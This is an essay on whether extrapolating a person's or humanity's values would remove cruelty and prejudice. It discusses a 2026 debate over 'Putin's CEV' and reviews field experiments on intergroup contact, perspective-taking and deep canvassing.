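These questions came up again in 2026, in a dispute about whether the result would be terrible if one person gained control of a very powerful AI and used it to extrapolate their own values. CEV was meant for humanity as a whole, but people now often use the term for a single person's extrapolated wishes. Habryka (2026) regards Vladimir Putin as a bad man, but argues in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that Putin's extrapolated wishes would probably lead to a good future, at least compared with an empty one or one that an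 AI shaped around inhuman values.

Habryka mainly argues that much of what looks like an evil character is a response to incentives. A dictator who relies on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would prefer. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. In the table's terms, this hostility serves another aim and should disappear once the dictator is secure. Habryka also thinks that people exaggerate the wickedness of foreign leaders, and that competence helps someone gain power more than cruelty does.

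In the comments, Thane Ruthenis replied that plenty of people enjoy having power over others for its own sake, and that some enjoy having an outgroup they are allowed to be cruel to. Kaj Sotala pointed to Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea, who he thinks became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. These examples count against the idea that security makes rulers gentler, but they aren't decisive, because a dictator with no organized opposition can still fear a coup, and none of these men had anything like the permanent safety that Habryka imagines.

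Habryka also argues that even people with real hatred want only a limited amount of suffering. A dictator who hates a man named Bob could torture him forever, and could do the same to thousands of other enemies. That would be horrible, but it would take up a tiny part of a future containing trillions of people. To make the torture comparable in scale to the good, the dictator would have to create trillions of copies of Bob to torture, and Habryka expects hardly anyone to want that. Sotala thinks this makes hatred too intellectual. Someone who hates Bob obsessively might be furious that Bob isn't suffering more, and once Bob can suffer no more, the only way to add suffering is to make copies of him. Habryka answers that this sounds like a compulsion that people would be glad to lose if they thought about it. Sotala agrees that some would, but expects others to identify with the urge and protect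 it.

Sadism raises a different problem because it need not have a particular target. Another commenter argued that people who enjoy cruelty might endlessly explore new forms of it, much as others explore art. Habryka concedes that such people would be much more dangerous than those who hate particular enemies, but he considers them extremely rare and puts the chance that Putin is one of them at about 3%. A 3% chance is still a substantial risk when one person's wishes would determine the whole future.

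Perhaps sadists want only the feeling they get from cruelty. One commenter compared cruelty to watching films, which people stop doing when they no longer enjoy it, whereas parents go on looking after their children even when it is miserable. If Dale wants only the feeling, a convincing illusion of suffering refugees would satisfy him, and no refugee would have to suffer. If he would feel cheated on learning that it was an illusion, he wants the suffering itself. Habryka is wary of this argument because one can redescribe almost any wish as a wish for the feeling of having it fulfilled.

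Ruthenis also questioned whether correcting a false belief would remove the hatred it caused. Religious zealots might want sinners to burn because they believe God wants it. Over the years this could become their picture of a just world, and they might keep it after losing their faith. Their wish would then have moved from the first row of the table to the fourth or fifth. Another commenter objected that people might reliably discard cruelty on reflection even if it is a normal part of human nature. That is possible, but Habryka's argument holds only if it is true of nearly everyone who might end up in control.

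### Locking in values and the order of learning

All of this assumes that the dictator reflects. Zach Stein-Perlman expects that Putin would probably not change his mind on anything crucial, even with an obedient superintelligence to advise him, because people dislike being told that their convictions are wrong. Habryka finds this hard to believe, because Putin values intelligence and information and would have to work at staying the same over centuries or millennia. But people can learn a great deal about the world without questioning their aims, as another commenter pointed out, and they may prefer to lock in their current values.

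In a thought experiment posted as a reply on the online forum LessWrong in May 2026, Hitler gains perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind, and the outcome depends on which he gains first. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that Jews did not cause the things he blamed them for, and he is embarrassed. If the self-control comes first, he realizes that learning might change his values, and he makes his hatred permanent before he learns anything else.

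Locking in the hatred would be foolish if it were only a means to something else, because Hitler would be forcing himself to keep fighting people who, as he was about to discover, had never stood in his way. It makes more sense if his hatred of Jews is an end in itself or if he regards it as part of who he is. So whether a person locks in hostility before or after learning the facts matters most when they endorse the hostility or want it for its own sake. Information is also least likely to remove these kinds of hostility.

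One remedy is to require knowledge before self-modification. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay suggests another by allowing for "spread", meaning that a person's extrapolated wishes may vary with chance events or be impossible to predict. An AI could consider many possible orders of learning and self-modification, and treat differences between the results as uncertainty about what Hitler wants. It would then have less reason to act on his hatred, although some of the results would still include it.

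Some orders of experiences may be impossible to compare fairly. Sobel's example is that after many kisses, nobody can find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Similarly, someone who has spent years among people who despise an outgroup can no longer find out what meeting its members for the first time would have been like without those years. An AI could simulate a separate version of him for each order, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each version.

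### Which premises evidence could test

The disagreement is partly about how many people have wishes like Dale's, and the participants are guessing. The May reply estimates that somewhere between 5% and 50% of people value others' suffering for its own sake and would still do so with godlike powers. Someone replying to it guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure. Surveys can estimate how many people enjoy cruelty now, but not how many would still enjoy it after reflection.

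Several other premises are also empirical. If hostility mostly serves other aims, it should weaken when people become safer and richer, and when rivals stop competing for the same jobs or votes. If it mostly rests on false beliefs, correcting them should reduce it, and the reduction should last. If people generally disown their hatred, many should say they wish they hated less, and should use a reliable method for hating less if offered one. Habryka suggests surveying people on whether they would want to keep believing false things, and says his case would be harder to make if they did.

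Such studies cannot test some other premises. Habryka argues that if a future ruler created people only to admire him or to lose battles to him, minds built so narrowly would probably be unable to suffer. Whether he is right depends on what makes a mind conscious. He also assumes that enough flourishing can outweigh the endless torture of a few people. One of his critics would prefer no future at all to a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible, and measuring how common hatred is would not settle that disagreement.

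## Field experiments on contact between groups

The last of Yudkowsky's four clauses imagines people who had "grown up farther together". No experiment can create that condition, but researchers have had members of different groups share teams, desks or bedrooms, and measured how they felt about each other's groups. Intergroup contact is probably the most studied method of reducing prejudice, and estimates of how well it works have fallen sharply over the past twenty years.

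### Allport's hypothesis

In the 1940s, a researcher named Brophy surveyed white sailors in the US Merchant Marine, which had recently desegregated its crews. As Müller, Ninković and colleagues recount in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, a textbook chapter, sailors who had never served with a Black crewmate were the most prejudiced, and those who had done so on four or more voyages were the least. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned findings like this into the contact hypothesis, which holds that personal contact between groups reduces prejudice under the right conditions. Researchers usually list four:

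- The groups have equal status in the situation.
- They share a goal.
- They have to cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

Suppose the volunteer fire brigade in Martin's town recruits refugees on the same terms as everyone else, with the council's backing. If Martin joined, he would meet refugees under all four conditions, none of which would hold if he only passed them in the street. Allport expected little good from such casual contact, and warned that without something deeper, "the more contact the more trouble".

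Thomas Pettigrew, a student of Allport's, proposed in 1998 that contact works in four ways. People discover that some of their beliefs about the outgroup are false. They get used to treating its members decently and adjust their attitudes to match. They make friends, and they start to question what their own group considers normal. Full information could correct the false beliefs without any contact. Adjusting attitudes to match behavior is less clearly an improvement in thinking, since a man who has to be polite to refugees at work might infer from his own behavior that he has always liked them.

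### How the estimates fell

In 2006, Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies of more than 250,000 people in 38 countries and found that contact had an average effect on prejudice of 0.43σ. People seemed to feel more goodwill not only toward those they met but toward their whole group, and even toward groups that were not involved in the contact. Allport's conditions seemed to help but were not essential. Pettigrew and Tropp saw "little need to demonstrate further contact's general ability to lessen prejudice".

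In most of these studies, prejudiced people could have avoided contact, just as a sailor who disliked Black people could try to avoid mixed crews. About 71% of the studies were surveys of people's ordinary contact, 24% compared groups that weren't randomly assigned, and only 5% were experiments. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, therefore looked for randomized experiments, including newer ones, that measured outcomes at least a day after the contact began. They found 27, with an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. So contact seems to reduce prejudice even when people don't choose it.

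Other results in the same analysis were less encouraging. Contact reduced prejudice towards disabled people the most, and the average effect for ethnic, racial, religious and immigrant groups was 0.25σ. None of the studies of racial or ethnic prejudice included anyone over 25. The three experiments with pre-analysis plans (detailed preregistrations) had an average effect of 0.016σ, compared with 0.451σ for the rest. The plans may not explain the whole gap, because there were only three such experiments and they were also large studies outside the laboratory.

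By Lowe's account, a 2024 version of Clochard's meta-analysis extended the search to 44 papers and found an average of 0.22σ. Lowe's search of three registries, up to the end of 2023, was stricter. It turned up 2,483 entries, and 53 experiments met all three requirements:

1. The researchers registered it before they analysed the outcomes.
2. They randomized contact between groups that already existed, such as castes or religions.
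3. They measured at least one outcome that bears on prejudice or relations between the groups.

The 41 experiments with results involved 39,623 people in 23 countries. About half took place in poorer regions, and in about half the average participant was over 25, so this evidence depends much less on American students. But none were about race relations, which were Allport's original concern.

Lowe distinguishes contact alone from contact combined with another intervention. An experiment that compares mixed sports teams with single-group teams isolates contact, because everyone plays sport. If an experiment compares a mixed training course with no course, the training itself may have caused any change. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations for contact alone and 0.13 for the combinations. Lowe's earlier draft, which covered 34 experiments, put the effect of contact at about 0.05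 standard deviations. The version Lowe published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in August 2025 covers all 41 experiments and puts it at roughly 0.1.

The table converts each average to points on the 100-point feeling thermometer, using the same spread of 21.2 points as before. Some of Lowe's experiments allow both comparisons, so they count in both rows.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average effect | Thermometer points |
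|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, 5% of them experiments | 0.43σ | 9 |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 experiments with delayed outcomes | 0.39σ | 8 |
| Clochard, 2024 version | 44 papers on experiments | 0.22σ | 5 |
| Lowe, bundled contact | 22 preregistered experiments | 0.13σ | 3 |
| Lowe, contact alone | 25 preregistered experiments | 0.08σ | 2 |

Clochard's 2026 update is more favourable, with an average effect of 0.29σ. That falls to 0.24σ after a correction for publication bias, and to 0.17σ after a stricter one that reconstructs the average from the null and negative results. Even the lowest figure is twice Lowe's 0.08σ. But these corrections rely on estimates of what is missing from the published record, whereas Lowe could look most of it up. If the 12 registered experiments without results were mostly failures, the true average would be below 0.08σ.

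The average effect is also a poor guide to what one particular programme will do. Lowe assumes that the true effect differs from place to place, estimates how much after allowing for sampling error, and then predicts the effect in a new place. For contact alone, that effect has a 50% chance of being between roughly 0 and 0.15σ, and a 95% chance of being between -0.2σ and 0.35σ. On the thermometer, the 95% range is from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 7. About three in four new programmes should do at least a little good, and the rest would probably do a little harm.

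### Football in Iraq and cricket in India

The Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014 and drove about 100,000 Christians from the region. Many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes two-month football leagues for displaced Christians in two northern cities. Forty-two amateur Christian teams each received three extra players. A random draw gave some teams three Muslims, who had also fled the Islamic State, and gave the others three Christians.

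At first, some players complained to the organizers that Muslims would ruin the league. Müller and colleagues write that by the middle of the season, some Christians were pooling money to pay for their Muslim teammates' taxis.

Players with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more willing to join a mixed team the next season and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims every week. Some were training with Muslims who hadn't been their teammates, since 15% of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

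Mousa also measured how the players treated Muslims they had never met. Everyone received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a Muslim-majority city 40 minutes away by car. They were also invited to a mixed dinner and could give their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organization or to a charity that served both groups. Having Muslim teammates made no detectable difference to any of these choices. It also didn't make players more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less likely to blame Muslim civilians for what had happened to Christians. Only attitudes about national unity clearly improved, by 0.43σ, mainly because more players agreed that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

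The Islamic State had driven the players from their homes, so some may have felt goodwill towards strangers but still avoided eating out in a city the group had captured. But they could easily have answered the question about blame differently, and their answers stayed the same.

In an experiment that is one of the 41, Lowe randomly assigned young men in India to single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams. Men whose teammates all came from other castes chose about 50% more other-caste players for a future match. They also traded and made friends with other-caste men who hadn't been on their team, but these effects were weaker, and Lowe sees no sign that they reached beyond the village.

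### Classes, desks and barracks

Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren ran 16 weeks of computer classes for young men in northern Nigeria, where Christians and Muslims have often fought. They randomly assigned men to a mixed class, a class of their own religion or no class. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less in a dictator game than men from the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination.

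Men from the single-religion classes gave more money to both religious groups than men who took no class, but the increase was larger for their own group. Suppose that a man who has taken no class gives 50 naira to a stranger of his own religion and 40 to one of the other. After a single-religion class, he gives 65 and 45. The gap has doubled from 10 to 20, so by the usual measure he discriminates twice as much, even though he gives more to outsiders than before. His favouritism towards his own group has increased, but this need not involve any wish to harm the other. The result may also be unusual. Across five experiments that made the same comparison, Lowe finds that time spent with one's own group had an average effect of 0.03σ, which is indistinguishable from zero.

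In Hungary, Felix Elwert, Tamás Keller and Andreas Kotsadam randomized the seating plans of state schools. One study, with 2,395 pupils, was about ethnic relations, mainly between Roma pupils and others, and another, with 2,776 pupils, was about gender. The children were about 12 and spent hundreds of hours side by side. Sharing a desk had no detectable effect on discrimination or friendships between ethnic groups, or on what pupils thought of the other gender's abilities. Year groups that happened to have more Roma pupils had more friendships between ethnic groups but just as much discrimination.

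The most intensive test took place in the Norwegian army. Recruits share a room for eight weeks of boot camp, wear the same uniform, hold the same rank and depend on each other to finish their tasks. Henning Finseraas and Kotsadam found that soldiers who roomed with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to hold the broader view that immigrants make Norway a better place to live.

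In a second Norwegian experiment, men who shared rooms with women had more egalitarian views about gender at first, but the effect had disappeared after six months. Lowe's average includes only the later measurement, because the researchers had not preregistered the earlier one, so it probably understates the short-term effect of contact. To extrapolate these men's values, someone would have to decide whether their views in the barracks or their views half a year later were closer to what they would want on reflection.

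A vocational course in Afghanistan gave locals more than 300 hours with migrants. Yang-Yang Zhou and Jason Lyall found no change in how the locals felt about migrants or behaved towards them, either soon after the course or eight months later. Their estimates are precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

### Do Allport's conditions matter?

Improving the conditions of contact may not help, since the Norwegian barracks already met all four. Among in-person experiments that met all four conditions and lasted at least four hours, Lowe finds an average effect of only 0.05 standard deviations.

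Experiments that vary a single condition are more favourable to Allport. Kenneth Greene and colleagues had people in Mexico spend ten minutes online with a supporter of a rival party, answering trivia questions and discussing whether Mexicans care more about friendship or professional success. Some pairs learned that both partners' answers would count equally towards their reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both kinds of contact made people more tolerant straight away, but only equal-status contact still had an effect three weeks later, a difference that measuring only on the day would have missed.

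The cricket leagues tested the effect of common goals, because each man was randomly assigned both teammates and opponents. Playing alongside men from other castes improved relations between castes, while playing against them seemed to worsen relations, though that estimate is imprecise. Lowe also paid some teams for team performance and others for individual performance. Individual pay gave teammates a reason to compete with each other, but it did not undo the benefit of playing together.

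Arkadev Ghosh found that mixing Hindus and Muslims in a West Bengal factory slowed production on tasks that needed constant coordination, but not on tasks that people could do mostly on their own. Yet Hindus' attitudes to Muslims improved only when they worked on the tasks that needed constant coordination. Working through the difficulties in coordinating may have helped.

Clochard asked online participants to rate how well each of the 61 papers' experiments met the conditions. The raters judged that no experiment fully met any of them, although nearly all the papers claim to meet at least one. Experiments with stronger common goals also had smaller effects, the opposite of the result in the cricket leagues. This may be because researchers take more care over the conditions when the groups have recently been at war, which may also be when prejudice is hardest to change. The experiments that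 randomize a condition avoid this problem, so they are better evidence. They suggest that Allport's conditions help, but that meeting them does not guarantee a large effect.

### Why goodwill stays with the people met

The Iraqi result, in which players befriended teammates but treated strangers as before, is fairly typical. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found that effects on attitudes or behaviour towards the outgroup as a whole were 0.14σ to 0.20σ smaller than effects on outcomes that included people the participants had met. Only six experiments on contact alone and six on bundled contact measured both kinds of outcome, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Clochard finds a smaller gap in the wider literature, where effects on attitudes or behaviour towards the whole outgroup are still clearly positive.

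This limits what contact could contribute to value extrapolation. An AI that combined everyone's wishes would have to include what people want for strangers, who make up most of any large outgroup. A Christian player's wishes for three Muslim teammates would count for very little beside his wishes for millions of other Muslims.

Meeting more members of a group may help reduce prejudice against it. Anujit Chakraborty and colleagues had Hindus in India work for six days with either the same Muslim or a different one each day. Those who worked with one person formed more social and economic ties than those who worked with six. Only those who worked with six changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, but they did not behave differently towards Muslims they hadn't met.

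Psychologists disagree about whether people should be thinking about group membership during contact. Some want to play it down, so that participants get to know each other as individuals and stop thinking in categories. Others reply that if a participant forgets his colleague is a refugee, nothing he learns about the colleague will affect his view of refugees. They want participants to see the people they meet as typical of their group. Researchers running field experiments often avoid mentioning groups for the practical reason that doing so would reveal the study's purpose.

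Better thinking sometimes means generalizing less. People tend to underestimate how much the members of an outgroup differ from one another. Someone who believes that refugees are all alike will draw sweeping conclusions from one friendly refugee or one thief. As he meets more refugees, he should learn that they vary, and then each new acquaintance should change his view of the group less. Lowe suggests that correcting this mistake may be one of the main things contact can do. The correction would make people less likely to blame refugees for one another's crimes, but also less likely to credit the whole group for one person's kindness.

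### Online conversations

Seven of Lowe's experiments took place online, nearly all by text message, and their effects were about 0.25σ larger than those of in-person contact. In one, Erin Rossiter and Taylor Carlson had Democrats and Republicans chat in pairs about the 2020 US election, while a control group wrote essays on the same subject. Three days later, those who had chatted were 0.36σ less hostile to the other party than the control group.

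Typing to a stranger may cause less anxiety than sitting next to one. Online studies may also be easier to run well, with participants paying closer attention to both the conversation and the survey. Or participants may find it easier to guess what the researchers want in such an artificial setting. Experiments that told online participants the hypothesis found almost no change in their answers, which is some evidence against this last explanation. However, those participants hadn't just spent several minutes in a friendly conversation.

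The kind of group matters too. Six of the seven online experiments paired supporters of rival parties, who may have less prejudice to overcome than groups with a history of violence. But the seventh, in which Hindus and Muslims in India talked on WhatsApp, also found strong positive effects. To separate the effect of the medium from that of the groups, researchers would need to randomly assign the same kinds of people to meet online or in person, as Lowe recommends.

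### When contact backfires

Ryan Enos placed pairs of Spanish speakers on commuter train platforms, where other passengers saw and heard them but did not talk to them. Non-Hispanic passengers became more hostile to immigration. Allport would have predicted this, since none of his conditions applied.

Harm from well-designed contact is rarer and more puzzling. In Lebanon, Mousa and colleagues assigned Lebanese and Syrian adolescents to mixed or separate classes in a 12-week programme of psychological and social support. Two weeks after the programme ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. In West Bengal, Ghosh and colleagues ran two-week camps for Hindu and Muslim boys and varied the religious mix of each team. Afterwards, boys with more teammates from the other religion were 0.22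 standard deviations less willing to play with a stranger from that religion.

In both cases the drop came from the dominant group, the Lebanese in one and the Hindus in the other. Mousa and colleagues suggest that participants had had enough of the other group for a while. That would be weariness rather than hostility, and it fits the improvement in what the Lebanese adolescents said.

The camps also did more good than the comparison between teams suggests. Hindus who attended improved by 0.15σ on a combined measure, and Muslims by 0.10σ, compared with boys who stayed at home. Their new friendships across religions lasted at least a year. Some contact may therefore help even if additional contact does not. Part of the benefit seems to have come from lectures on an inclusive idea of the Indian nation, which shows why programmes that combine several interventions are hard to interpret. Harm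 is uncommon in the wider literature, where Clochard counts 8 significantly negative effects among 209.

### The defence of contact

Pettigrew disputes that contact has smaller effects in better studies. He and Tropp found larger effects in the more rigorous studies they reviewed, and in 2016 he reported the same of newer research. Paluck and colleagues found the opposite when they used pre-analysis plans as the mark of rigour. Both findings could be correct, because the two sides define rigour differently. A study that assigns people at random and measures their attitudes reliably may still have been published only because it found that contact worked, a problem that preregistration addresses but random assignment does not.

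In 2021, Pettigrew called contact theory "one of the best-supported theories in social psychology". If the theory is only that contact usually reduces prejudice, Lowe's results are consistent with it. Lowe recommends that policymakers keep using contact where it costs little, as with a seating plan, and doubts that other methods would do better under the same strict test. *What reduces prejudice in the real world?*, a meta-analysis of field experiments since 2009, suggests that perspective-taking and some other less common approaches may have larger effects than contact. But its average effect across all methods is 0.37σ, close to the effects reported in contact research before anyone restricted the analysis to registered experiments.

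Experiments on individuals may also miss changes in what a community considers acceptable. If one villager in ten joins a mixed team, the other nine may keep him from acting on his new attitude. He may also influence the others, which would make the effect look smaller because researchers use some of them as the comparison group. In Nigeria, Christopher Grady and colleagues randomized fifteen whole communities where farmers and herders were in conflict. Ten spent 18 months running joint committees, building shared projects such as boreholes and holding public meetings, and five did not. People in the ten communities reported better attitudes and felt safer, even though most had not taken part directly. The sample was small, and the programme also provided $27,000 for projects and mediation for local leaders, so contact may not explain all of the improvement.

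Müller and colleagues offer the defence that matters most for value extrapolation. They argue that the most important contact is deep relationships built over years, which researchers can't assign at random. The experiments fall far short of this. In Lowe's sample, the median amount of contact was one hour, and in half the experiments a participant met only one member of the outgroup. An extrapolation that let people grow up together could include decades of friendship with hundreds of people. Longer contact didn't produce larger effects in Lowe's sample or in Clochard's, where some programmes ran for as long as two and a half years. But these experiments assigned people to each other, for example as army roommates, so they didn't directly test long, deep friendships.

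Experiments published since Lowe's search ended in December 2023 have not settled the question. Clochard ranks 61 papers by effect size, largest first. A 2024 paper by Okunogbe is near the top. Okunogbe measured long-run outcomes among university graduates, including whether they had married someone from another group. A 2025 experiment with students from Hong Kong and Macau in mainland China is near the middle. A 2026 experiment on short conversations between members of different ethnic groups in Senegal is third from the bottom, just below the Hungarian experiment on seating plans.

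Researchers can randomize the opportunity to form friendships, but not the friendships themselves. Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth (2025) randomized this opportunity by improving some people's chances of getting a job abroad, and concluded that migration makes people more tolerant. Clochard excludes their experiment from the average because it did not create contact directly.

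## Experiments on perspective-taking and personal conversation

Contact requires bringing members of both groups together, which is expensive and can be dangerous during a conflict. Many psychologists have therefore tried to reduce prejudice without anyone meeting the outgroup. One common method is perspective-taking, in which a person imagines or hears how a situation looks and feels to a member of the outgroup. Imagining another person's life is about as close as this research comes to the reflection that value extrapolation relies on, because people can do it alone, using what they already know.

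About a third of the experiments in the 2021 review by Paluck and colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting an outgroup member or told them about somebody else's friendship with one. Their average effect was 0.37σ, but only 0.12σ among those that treated at least 78 people. Another quarter of the experiments trained participants to manage their thoughts or feelings about a group, including through perspective-taking. Their average effect was 0.35σ, but only 0.22σ among those that treated at least 78 people.

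Publication bias explains the smaller effects in larger experiments better than their setting does. Larger experiments tend to take place outside the laboratory, where people are distracted and harder to influence, but the review found the same strong decline among its 301 laboratory experiments.

### Imagining another person's life

Adida, Lo and Platas (2018), in *Perspective taking can promote short-term inclusionary behavior toward Syrian refugees*, describe the classic laboratory instruction, which asks participants to imagine a day as a member of the outgroup, "looking at the world through their eyes". Afterwards, participants rate the group's traits with less bias. Paluck and colleagues describe a more elaborate version in which participants climbed a staircase in restrictive knee pads to experience how old people move.

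Nearly all the training experiments in the review measured prejudice immediately after the training. A famous 2010 experiment on imagined meetings reported an effect of 0.86σ, or about 18 points on the feeling thermometer, but when the Many Labs project repeated it in many laboratories, the average effect was 0.10σ, or about 2 points.

Perspective-taking can also strengthen stereotypes. Jeanine Skorinko and Stacey Sinclair found in 2013 that this happened when participants took the perspective of someone who clearly fitted the stereotype. In another experiment, an exercise reduced prejudice among people who were already good at taking others' perspectives but increased it among those who were not. When the same researchers tried to replicate this, they found no effect on either group, so the increase may have been due to chance.

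Perspective-taking may fall short partly because people imagine others inaccurately. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether telling people to take someone's perspective helps them judge what that person thinks or feels. The instruction did not consistently improve their judgments, but talking to the person did help. If Martin imagines an ordinary day in a refugee's life, he may well include a burglary, and more time to imagine would add detail without correcting the mistake.

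In a contest that Calvin Lai and colleagues reported in 2014, research teams submitted 17 brief exercises for reducing the preference for white over Black people on the Implicit Association Test. The organizers tested them on more than 17,000 participants. Eight worked, but exercises that engaged participants with other people's perspectives generally did not. In 2016, Lai and colleagues tested how long such changes last. All nine exercises in the new experiments lowered scores immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later.

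This is a problem for one-hour courses on implicit bias, but it matters less for value extrapolation, because changes in implicit bias scores do not track changes in the attitudes people report. The evidence about considered attitudes that last comes from research on political canvassing.

### A retracted paper

In 2008, Californians passed Proposition 8, a ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage. Scientific American reports that the Los Angeles LGBT Center responded by developing "deep canvassing", in which volunteers go door to door and have long, personal conversations with voters. Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, who later co-wrote the 2021 review, published a study of the method in *Science* in December 2014. They reported that one conversation could increase support for same-sex marriage, and that the change was still there nine months later if the canvasser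 was gay.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla discovered irregularities in the data while working on their own study of the Center's canvassing, according to *LA LGBT Center's canvassing conversations reduce transphobia, study finds* (2016). *Science* retracted the paper on 28 May 2015. PBS reports that LaCour denied the accusations but said he could not prove his case because the original data no longer existed. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) says he admitted falsifying some details of the study, including how he collected the data.

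The retraction left open whether the canvassing worked, since nobody had yet tested it properly, and Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their experiment.

### The Miami experiment

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County banned discrimination against transgender people, and local campaigners feared a backlash. The following June, 56 canvassers visited voters there for conversations that lasted about ten minutes and went roughly like this:

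1. The canvasser explained that the voter might have to decide whether to keep the law, and asked for their opinion.
2. The canvasser played a video with arguments on both sides.
3. The voter described a time when other people had judged them for being different.
4. The canvasser encouraged the voter to see a similarity between that experience and the lives of transgender people.
5. The voter said whether and how the conversation had changed their mind.

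Broockman and Kalla also sent canvassers to a comparison group to talk about recycling. They compared only the people in each group who came to the door, because people who open the door to a stranger may differ from those who don't. They measured attitudes in a seemingly unrelated online survey with dozens of other questions, so participants had little reason to give answers that would please the canvassers.

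The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters, of whom 1,825 completed the first survey and 501 later came to the door. *Durably reducing transphobia* reports that the conversations warmed voters towards transgender people by about 10 points on the feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans warmed towards gay men and lesbians by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect on a combined scale of tolerance lasted at least three months. Transgender and other canvassers were both effective, whereas in LaCour's paper the effect depended on who the canvasser was.

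The two groups showed similar support for the law after three days and after three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the six-week survey. In that survey, voters who had discussed transgender people supported the law more than the recycling group did, by 0.36 points on a scale from -3 to +3. The researchers then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained, and support had recovered by the three-month survey.

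The conversations also worked on registered Republicans and on voters who had been less tolerant than average. But fewer than 3% of the voters who received a letter completed the first survey. Someone like Dale may not answer a university's letter, let alone tell a stranger about a time when he felt judged.

### Stories, arguments and listening

The Miami conversations combined so many elements that Broockman and Kalla could not tell which one mattered. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) began to separate the effects of these elements in three preregistered experiments with 6,869 voters.

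One experiment, about unauthorized immigrants, took place in Tennessee and California in the months before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. In the full version, canvassers listened without judging, talked about immigrants they knew, and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. They also corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. A shorter version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the exchange of stories.

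The full version had an average effect of 0.08σ across surveys up to about four and a half months later. The version with only arguments had an effect of 0.02σ, indistinguishable from zero. This comparison is also evidence against experimenter demand effects, because voters who heard only arguments could guess just as easily what the canvasser wanted.

The other two experiments were about transgender people and took place in four cities in 2016. At the door, some voters watched a video in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet. Others watched the same video and exchanged personal stories with the canvasser. Each version had an effect of 0.08σ. Phone conversations, which involved personal stories but no video, had an effect of 0.04σ.

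| Experiment | Voters reached | Average effect | Last survey | Share who answered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 501 | 0.16σ | 3 months | 77% |
| Tennessee and California, immigrants | 2,374 | 0.08σ with stories, 0.02σ without | about 4.5 months | 58% |
| Four cities at the door, transgender people | 1,858 | 0.08σ in both versions | 1 month | 53% |
| Four cities by telephone, transgender people | 2,637 | 0.04σ | 1 month | 72% |

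These averages include voters who gave their name and then refused to talk. Among those who did talk, the effects were 0.22σ in Miami and 0.12σ for the full conversations about immigrants. Many people skipped the last survey, but Kalla and Broockman found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which would be the most obvious source of bias.

None of the later experiments found an effect as large as Miami's. Kalla and Broockman had expected a smaller effect in the four-city canvass because the local organizations had less practice with long conversations. But first results are often the largest, and 0.08σ is also the average effect Lowe found for contact alone.

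In the immigration experiment, the share of welcoming policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by only about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. So some of the change probably came from mild supporters becoming firmer rather than opponents changing sides. By the last survey, voters who had exchanged stories were no longer clearly less prejudiced than those who had heard only arguments, although they still favoured more welcoming policies.

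Later experiments tested parts of the story exchange separately. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, distinguished between voters recalling a similar experience of their own and voters hearing about an outgroup member's experiences, which they call "perspective-getting". In three field experiments, the conversations were no less effective without the prompts to recall a similar experience, and conversations that used only perspective-getting had lasting effects.

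Listening also mattered less than expected. In *Listen for a change* (2025), trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers separately randomized whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and still had an effect five weeks later. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more deeply, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

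This is a mixed result for value extrapolation. Attitudes changed durably after a single conversation, even on a bitterly disputed subject. But the parts that most resemble reflection, such as searching one's own memory for a parallel or thinking harder about what was said, added little or no detectable effect. People changed because they heard about a life they had not known about. Extrapolation could include such stories under Yudkowsky's first clause, in which people know more, but extra thinking time alone would not provide them.

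### Online exercises in Hungary and the United States

In *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye*, Simonovits, Kezdi and Kardos tested perspective-taking online in Hungary, where the Roma are a stigmatized minority. Young Hungarian adults played either a game from a Roma person's perspective or an unrelated game. The perspective-taking game reduced prejudice by about 0.26σ immediately and about 0.16σ in a later survey. The paper reports that the effects lasted at least a month, but the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

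The main weakness is attrition. The perspective-taking game involved much more reading, and 34% of the people assigned to it were missing from the first survey, compared with 9% of the others. The most prejudiced players may have been the ones who quit.

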